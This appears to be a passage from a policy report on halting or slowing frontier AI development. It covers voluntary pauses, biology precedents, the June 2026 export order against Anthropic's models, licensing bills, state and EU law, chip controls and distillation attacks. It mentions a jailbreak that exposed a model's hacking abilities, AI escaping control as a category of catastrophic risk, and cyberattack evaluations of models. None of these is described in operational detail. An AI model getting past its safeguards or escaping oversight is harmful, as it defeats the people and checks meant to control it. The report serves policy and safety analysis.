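The replies were mostly favourable. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it would need another look. Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported evaluators, but he wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster and warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026)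 counts Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a dissenter, based on remarks he made two days before the essay.

A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused US organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. A and B would expect this response from C in the example. But not all Chinese officials dismiss the danger. White also reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security warned about threats from AI.

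Pachocki went further than most company leaders. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. His view could make a halt at OpenAI more likely, but it doesn't bind the company to one.

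### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The one-page document calls for four layers of protection, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes in more detail:

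- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to verify that they work;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices and that OpenAI's existing controls had failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

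None of the four layers requires a company to stop after a bad test result or to pause when a rival's model fails. The accord is voluntary, and only American companies signed it, so the Chinese developers behind the strongest open-weight models have promised nothing. Amodei called it only "a start", which fits better than the description by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. An external auditor and a board committee could help enforce a pause, but the companies would first have to agree on when to pause.

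### Whether a careful company should stay in the race

Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that a careful company there can pull its rivals towards better practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

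Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real and usually good, but objects that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. That harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safety standards are far too low. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully.

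Anthropic's models add to the pressure on its rivals. But if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would keep competing, so the field might slow only a little. Anthropic could answer part of the criticism by saying what evidence would make it stop and letting its embedded evaluators judge whether that evidence exists.

### When biologists stopped

Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop dangerous work before any law required it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work,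 with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

The pause in bird flu research began after two groups had done the worrying experiments. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such work. They extended it to a year while governments and funders considered new rules.

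Biologists acted much earlier over mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such cells, which could then spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to build mirror-image bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards making mirror-image cells.

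| Pause | Who could do the work | Who could enforce the pause | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | A small but growing number of laboratories, mostly academic | No one directly, though funders, journals and colleagues had influence | Mostly lifted after seven months; US containment rules for funded research followed in 1976 |
| H5N1 flu, from 2012 | Two groups had done it, and probably a few dozen more could have | No one directly, though governments funded most of the work | Researchers lifted it after a year; the US paused funding for similar work from 2014 to 2017 |
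| Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | No one; the scientists thought it at least ten years away | Mainly funders | No end date |

### What carries over to AI

All three groups of biologists asked colleagues to give up only specific experiments, which made the requests easier to accept. An AI company can sometimes limit a halt in the same way, for example by stopping only research runs in which agents have internet access. But one training run can produce both a dangerous skill and the skills that customers pay for, so an AI company that halts training usually gives up much more than these biologists did.

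Biologists also had less to gain from cheating than AI companies do. An academic who broke the 1974 pause would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it, which would have revealed the violation to colleagues. An AI company can profit from a new model without telling anyone how it trained it, or use the model secretly in its own research. Outside inspection therefore matters much more in AI than it did in these cases.

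Public funders could pressure most of the biologists by refusing to pay for their work, as the US government did in 2014 when it paused funding for the riskiest virus experiments. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who want new models. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so many investors would lose money if a long halt lowered those expectations. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could pressure developers instead, but they also profit from continued growth.

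The pauses also differed in how well scientists had planned for what would follow them. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause and an international meeting in the same letter, and the meeting produced rules that let most work resume. The flu researchers set a 60-day deadline but had no agreed rules to replace the pause when it expired. An AI developer that announces a halt should therefore say what work it will do in the meantime, what evidence would let it resume, and who will judge that evidence.

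The warning about mirror-image bacteria came when nobody had a nearly finished product to give up. AI companies can still act this early on abilities that their models don't yet have, such as carrying out AI research without human help. They would find it easier to agree now to pause if a model fails a test, while nobody knows whose will fail first, than after a test has shown which company would lose most. If the competition authorities approved, a single auditor could administer the agreement and tell every participant when a model failed. That could halt the leading companies for a few weeks or months, but anyone who refused to sign could continue unless a government had the power to stop them.

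## Stopping or licensing development by law

A government can force a developer to stop if the law gives it the power. The closest real case came in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the suspension covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

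The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip suppliers about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but had never issued one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce relied on both a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

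The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. But according to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned officials that researchers could access the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

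The rule allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. It also gave access to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

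### Speed, secrecy and review

The order took effect within hours, so in a case of real danger, almost all of the replication lag would have remained when the halt began. The government moved this fast partly by skipping steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the government's risk assessments came from CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

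Because of the secrecy, Anthropic did not know exactly what it had to fix, and other developers could not check whether their models had the same weakness. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed, the order also set a standard that no company could meet. Anthropic warned that applying that standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because every known safeguard has some narrow weakness.

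No judge had to approve the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown gives reasons to take this argument seriously. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have that power.

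The first letter set no test for lifting the halt, so the two sides had to negotiate one. None of the conditions Sobhan lists required Anthropic to show that the jailbreak no longer worked, so the public can't tell whether the halt ended because the danger had passed or because the government had received enough promises.

Export law is also a poor tool for stopping development. It covers transfers to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could have continued training a successor throughout the 18 days.

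### Licensing without a licensing law

The June executive order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Yet on June 26, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It prepared a broad launch only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler's testimony supports them, since he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

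According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies must build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and developers can then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this benchmark as a sound foundation for a mandatory system. But the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders don't know what result would delay a release or what would end the delay.

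The framework gives officials a lot of room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a model, or holds back a company while approving a rival in which his family has invested. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration could demand political concessions in return for approval. Neither gives evidence that this has happened under the framework, but secret criteria would make such abuse hard to detect.

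The arrangement may also fail when a government most needs it. In a separate article, Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing that had no basis in statute. The informal system works as long as companies prefer to cooperate, and a company would have much more reason to sue over a halt of many months than over a two-week delay.

### What a legal power needs to specify

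A statute could give the government any of the five powers in the table. No US federal law yet requires approval to release a model or a licence to train one, so the entries for these describe how such schemes usually work. The other entries draw on a bill or an existing law.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act, July version) | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Fast hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |
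| Approval before release | Developer wants to release a covered model | Regulator | Within the agency, then the courts | Fines, and a court order to withdraw the model |
| Licence to train | Developer plans a training run above a set size | Regulator | Within the agency, then the courts | Fines, and loss of the licence |
| Recall (EU AI Act) | Commission judges it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
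| Liability | Model causes harm | Court | Higher court | Damages |

### Emergency orders

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has the most detailed US design. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make or release a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

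After a failed test at one of the largest companies, a licensed outside verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

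The bill would correct most of the faults of the June letter. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, Congress would receive a copy, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still try to use export law by citing a different danger, such as foreign spying.

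The word "imminent" could make an order hard to justify, because a model that fails a test while locked in a secure laboratory may be dangerous without being about to hurt anyone. The developer could argue that securing the model had removed the grounds for an order, even if it planned to train a stronger model next.

Followers could also undermine the legal case for a halt. Under the bill's definition, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Once someone publishes an open-weight model that gives the same help, the Secretary would struggle to renew an order on that ground. A full provisional order followed by a full final one lasts 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is near the low end of the 4 to 7 month lag that AISI measured for cyberattack. The first renewal could therefore come up just as followers catch up. That may be the right time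 to reconsider a halt on release, but followers catching up would be a bad reason to lift a halt on further training.

The fines may not deter a large company. One violation that continued throughout a 90-day order would cost at most $900 million, whereas the halt in the earlier worked example cost $10 billion. The threat of criminal charges against executives would probably be a stronger deterrent.

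### Approval before release

An emergency order requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. Under an approval rule, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, and a failed or inconclusive test keeps the model off the market without further action by officials. An approval rule suits a danger that nobody can yet measure well, but it also delays harmless models.

Approval works only if the regulator can assess models as fast as developers submit them. Suppose an agency can assess 10 models a year and developers submit 15. After two years, 10 models will be waiting, and the next one submitted will wait a year. Officials would then face great pressure to approve models after a superficial check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, makes the same point about CAISI's staff and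 tools. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

A rule that covers only release also lets the developer use the model internally. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### Licences to train

If training required a licence, the regulator could respond to a failed test by refusing to license the developer's next run, or by requiring better security first. It would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, using tests of the current one and a forecast of how much capability the new run would add.

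Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from Trahan's office, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles such a licence, although the statement only has to give the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $10,000 a day. Officials would know whom to call after a failed test, but the statement would not give them a reason to refuse the next run.

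### Recall and liability

A recall power covers dangers that testers find after release. Customers may already depend on the model by then, so a recall is usually more disruptive than a refusal to approve it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic could shut Fable down in June because it ran the model on its own servers, but a developer can't shut down copies that run on downloaded weights.

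Liability makes a developer pay damages if it goes ahead after a failed test and someone gets hurt, but it doesn't stop the developer from going ahead. The test record could help victims show that the company knew about the danger. That could also tempt companies not to test, so liability works best alongside a legal duty to test.

Damages also can't exceed what a company can pay. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for at most a twentieth of it, unless it has insurance. Liability therefore deters small followers least, even though their models may do just as much harm.

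### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The July bill would have barred states from making their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

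Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could set binding limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. That could provide a legal basis for the compute caps described earlier, or for a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that the emergency power would cover only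 serious and immediate dangers.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act fits the problem best because it covers internal use and research. Its main weakness is that, although emergency orders would be available almost at once, most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the lags AISI measured hold, followers would catch up with today's best hacking models well before then.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Congress can write bills quickly but takes longer to pass them. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so unless these pass by early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

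### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers this the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. None of these laws gives officials a general power to halt a model that fails a test.

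California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) can help enforce a halt, because it holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. If a company says in its framework that it will stop at some threshold and then carries on, the state can seek a penalty. But a company can also promise less in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

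SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier, stricter California bill would have capped them at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the California law, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies two important differences. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and its regulators can write detailed rules, while California's officials can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. New York could therefore respond faster if a new kind of test became important.

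### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest existing recall power. It lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

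The Commission can use these powers only on models that a company has put on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model from European customers but could not stop an American company from training it or using it in the United States. The Act's percentage fine is a stronger deterrent than California's fixed one. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion.

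| Measure | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders covering development, internal use and release (July version) | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders, power to block release, limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |
| Federal voluntary framework | None formally, but export controls remain a threat | Complete since August, unpublished |
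| California SB 53 | None; penalties for breaking a published framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None; penalties and state rulemaking | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Enforcement date passed in August |

### Deciding who is covered

Legislators usually decide which developers to regulate by their computing power or finances. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer of such a model counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

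Officials can check these figures without knowing what a model can do, and a small company can see at once that most of the rules don't apply to it. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules may miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, ten times the bill's threshold. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, it would take between seven months and about two years before a developer could train a model with the same ability below the threshold. Distillation could shorten this delay, because the bill counts the operations used to train a model and later change it, but apparently not those used to train a stronger model whose answers it copied.

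The July version would make this worse over time. According to its summary, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models become large and harmless, but as training gets cheaper, officials would need to lower them.

A capability threshold covers any model with the dangerous capability, whatever it cost to train, but someone has to test the model first. A small developer may lack the skill to test its model properly, or may prefer not to know the result. The federal framework relies on developers to come forward, and the July FRONTIER Act requires only very large ones to hire an outside verifier. A start-up could train a model as dangerous as Astra without any official learning about it until someone got hurt.

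The better design uses compute to decide who must run a simple test, and the test result to decide who faces a halt. Only models that scored high on the test would go on to a full assessment. The compute threshold for testing could then be much lower than 10²⁶, because most developers would only have to run the simple test. The computing for that test need not be expensive. At the price AISI reported, ten attempts on its simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $460, although expert testers cost far more.

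The EU AI Act already contains part of this design. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or reach are comparable. To use that power, the Commission's staff would need to test small models routinely, including ones whose developers never contacted them. They should test them before release where they can, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

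### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If lawyers, audits and tests cost $20 million a year, they add 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers.

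*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, replies that the July bill's spending thresholds spare small innovators. This answers much of the objection, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. But the same exemption lets a small developer build a dangerous model without an outside check. A legislature can narrow that gap without overburdening start-ups if it pays for the simple test and reserves the expensive duties for models that score high on it.

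Halts also hurt incumbents more than most regulation does. The June order took a leading company's newest models off the market while its rivals kept selling theirs, and the government then also delayed OpenAI's launch. An established company may welcome a licence it expects to get easily, but a law that can suspend its best model for months gives smaller rivals time to catch up.

Licensing is most likely to protect incumbents where officials have wide discretion, because the largest companies have the most lobbyists and the closest contacts in government. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, and they would help a start-up more than OpenAI, which can negotiate directly with the White House. They would do little about foreign competitors. A developer in China that sells nothing in the United States can ignore an American licensing requirement,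 so any rule that slows American companies also helps that developer.

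## Slowing trailing developers through chips, cloud access and security

A licensing law can't stop a developer abroad, but that developer still depends on chips that it buys or rents from others. It can also save much of the work by training on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's weights or methods. A government or the leading company can restrict access to all of these, though some restrictions take effect much faster than others.

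| What the follower needs | Measure | Main ways round it | How soon it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls on chips, memory and chip-making equipment | Smuggling, home-made chips | Months to years, because chips already delivered keep working |
| Rented computing | Licences for data centres, customer checks | Front companies, rentals below the threshold | About three months under the current US rule |
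| The leader's outputs | Detecting and banning accounts that copy them | Fake accounts, other companies' models | Days |
| The leader's weights or methods | Security inside the company | Hackers, insiders, staff who change jobs | Only if in place before the theft |

Even a large cut in a follower's computing power has a limited effect. According to the lag formula, halving that power adds about eight months to the lag if algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, four months if it rises tenfold, and two months if it rises sixtyfold.

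### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and restricts the equipment China would need to make equivalents. In 2023, the United States restricted more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The most important items are the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

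Epoch AI estimates that under these controls Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the extremes of the estimate. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

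*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't supply enough to meet demand in China.

Satellite images provide a separate check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units and used the amount of heat these could remove to calculate how much power the computers inside could use. They then inferred the likely chips from Huawei's sales figures. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

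These figures show that China is short of computing power, but not that the shortage lengthens the replication lag. The lag that AISI measured in cyberattack capability narrowed despite years of export controls, though it might have been shorter still without them. Chinese developers also had ways to make up the shortage, including smuggling. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and said that America's real advantage was its total computing power.

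*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China. Some of this gap is innocent, because Taiwan records the next country a server goes to, China records where it was made, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia had an implied average price of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers.

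Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that site's power use at 170 megawatts. At the same ratio of computing to power, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 715,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's chips deliver more computing per watt than Huawei's. Smuggling may therefore have brought China about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, though some of those chips may have arrived in earlier years.

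The United States has also relaxed its own controls. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP calculates that unrestricted sales could shrink America's advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. During a halt, refusing these licences would be quicker than writing a new rule.

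### Rented computing and the November rule

Chinese developers could also rent chips located outside China. The US Commerce Department had treated rented computing power as outside its export rules since 2009, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. To close this gap, the department's export-control bureau issued a rule that took effect on November 19 (BIS, 2026).

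Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count together. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

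The rule depends on operators knowing who their customers are. A proper check establishes who is renting, who ultimately owns that company, and how much computing power it uses across all its accounts. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports similar conditions in the H200 licences, under which exporters must list the intended remote users from such countries, verify customers, and limit transfers of model weights. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented chips or get round the existing rules.

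The best evidence that losing rented chips would slow a follower comes from unnamed sources. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and people close to an affected company may exaggerate the damage.

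Doubling the time between a developer's releases doesn't double the replication lag. If a developer releases a model every six months, an ability it has already matched goes unreleased for three months on average. With a year between releases, the average is six months. The lag therefore grows by about three months, or more if the later models are also weaker than they would have been. In the earlier hypothetical case, delaying the follower by three months would have eliminated the dangerous period. But every other follower would need a similar delay, because attackers can use whichever open-weight model comes out first.

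Determined customers can get round the rule by renting through a front company, or by splitting their work between unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold. Splitting the work makes a single large training run difficult but works well enough for experiments and generating training data. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

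Enforcement is also slow compared with the lag between leading and trailing developers. US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024, and the criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026. That is several times as long as a follower might need to catch up.

### Copying the leader's outputs

Distillation lets a trailing developer make up for some of the computing power it lacks by training on the answers of a leading developer's model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax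 accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily generate, so a limit on each account would not have caught the copiers. The company has to find groups of accounts that behave alike. According to xskill, a market-news site, the countermeasures Anthropic announced include classifiers that detect suspicious requests, "fingerprints" of the copiers' behaviour, stricter account checks and sharing information with other laboratories. The company also has to act quickly, since MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

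There is some evidence that blocking distillation works. One of The Business Times's sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against it had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was designed with about 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, Z.ai made up for some of the delay with a more efficient design.

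The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 may show a second effect, that a follower can copy most of a leader's abilities but miss the dangerous ones. K3 failed to build the browser attacks described earlier. UK AISI and CAISI also found that it reached only step 17 on average in a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, which fits The Decoder's explanation that those filters hide hacking skills from anyone copying Claude's answers. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3 and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips.

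The two institutes don't mention distillation. Writing working attacks is hard, and Moonshot may not have trained K3 for it. Even if Anthropic's filters caused the weakness, they may not have delayed Moonshot for long. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came out less than four months later and roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks. Those tests don't involve the same browser flaws, so Moonshot may still be behind at writing working attacks.

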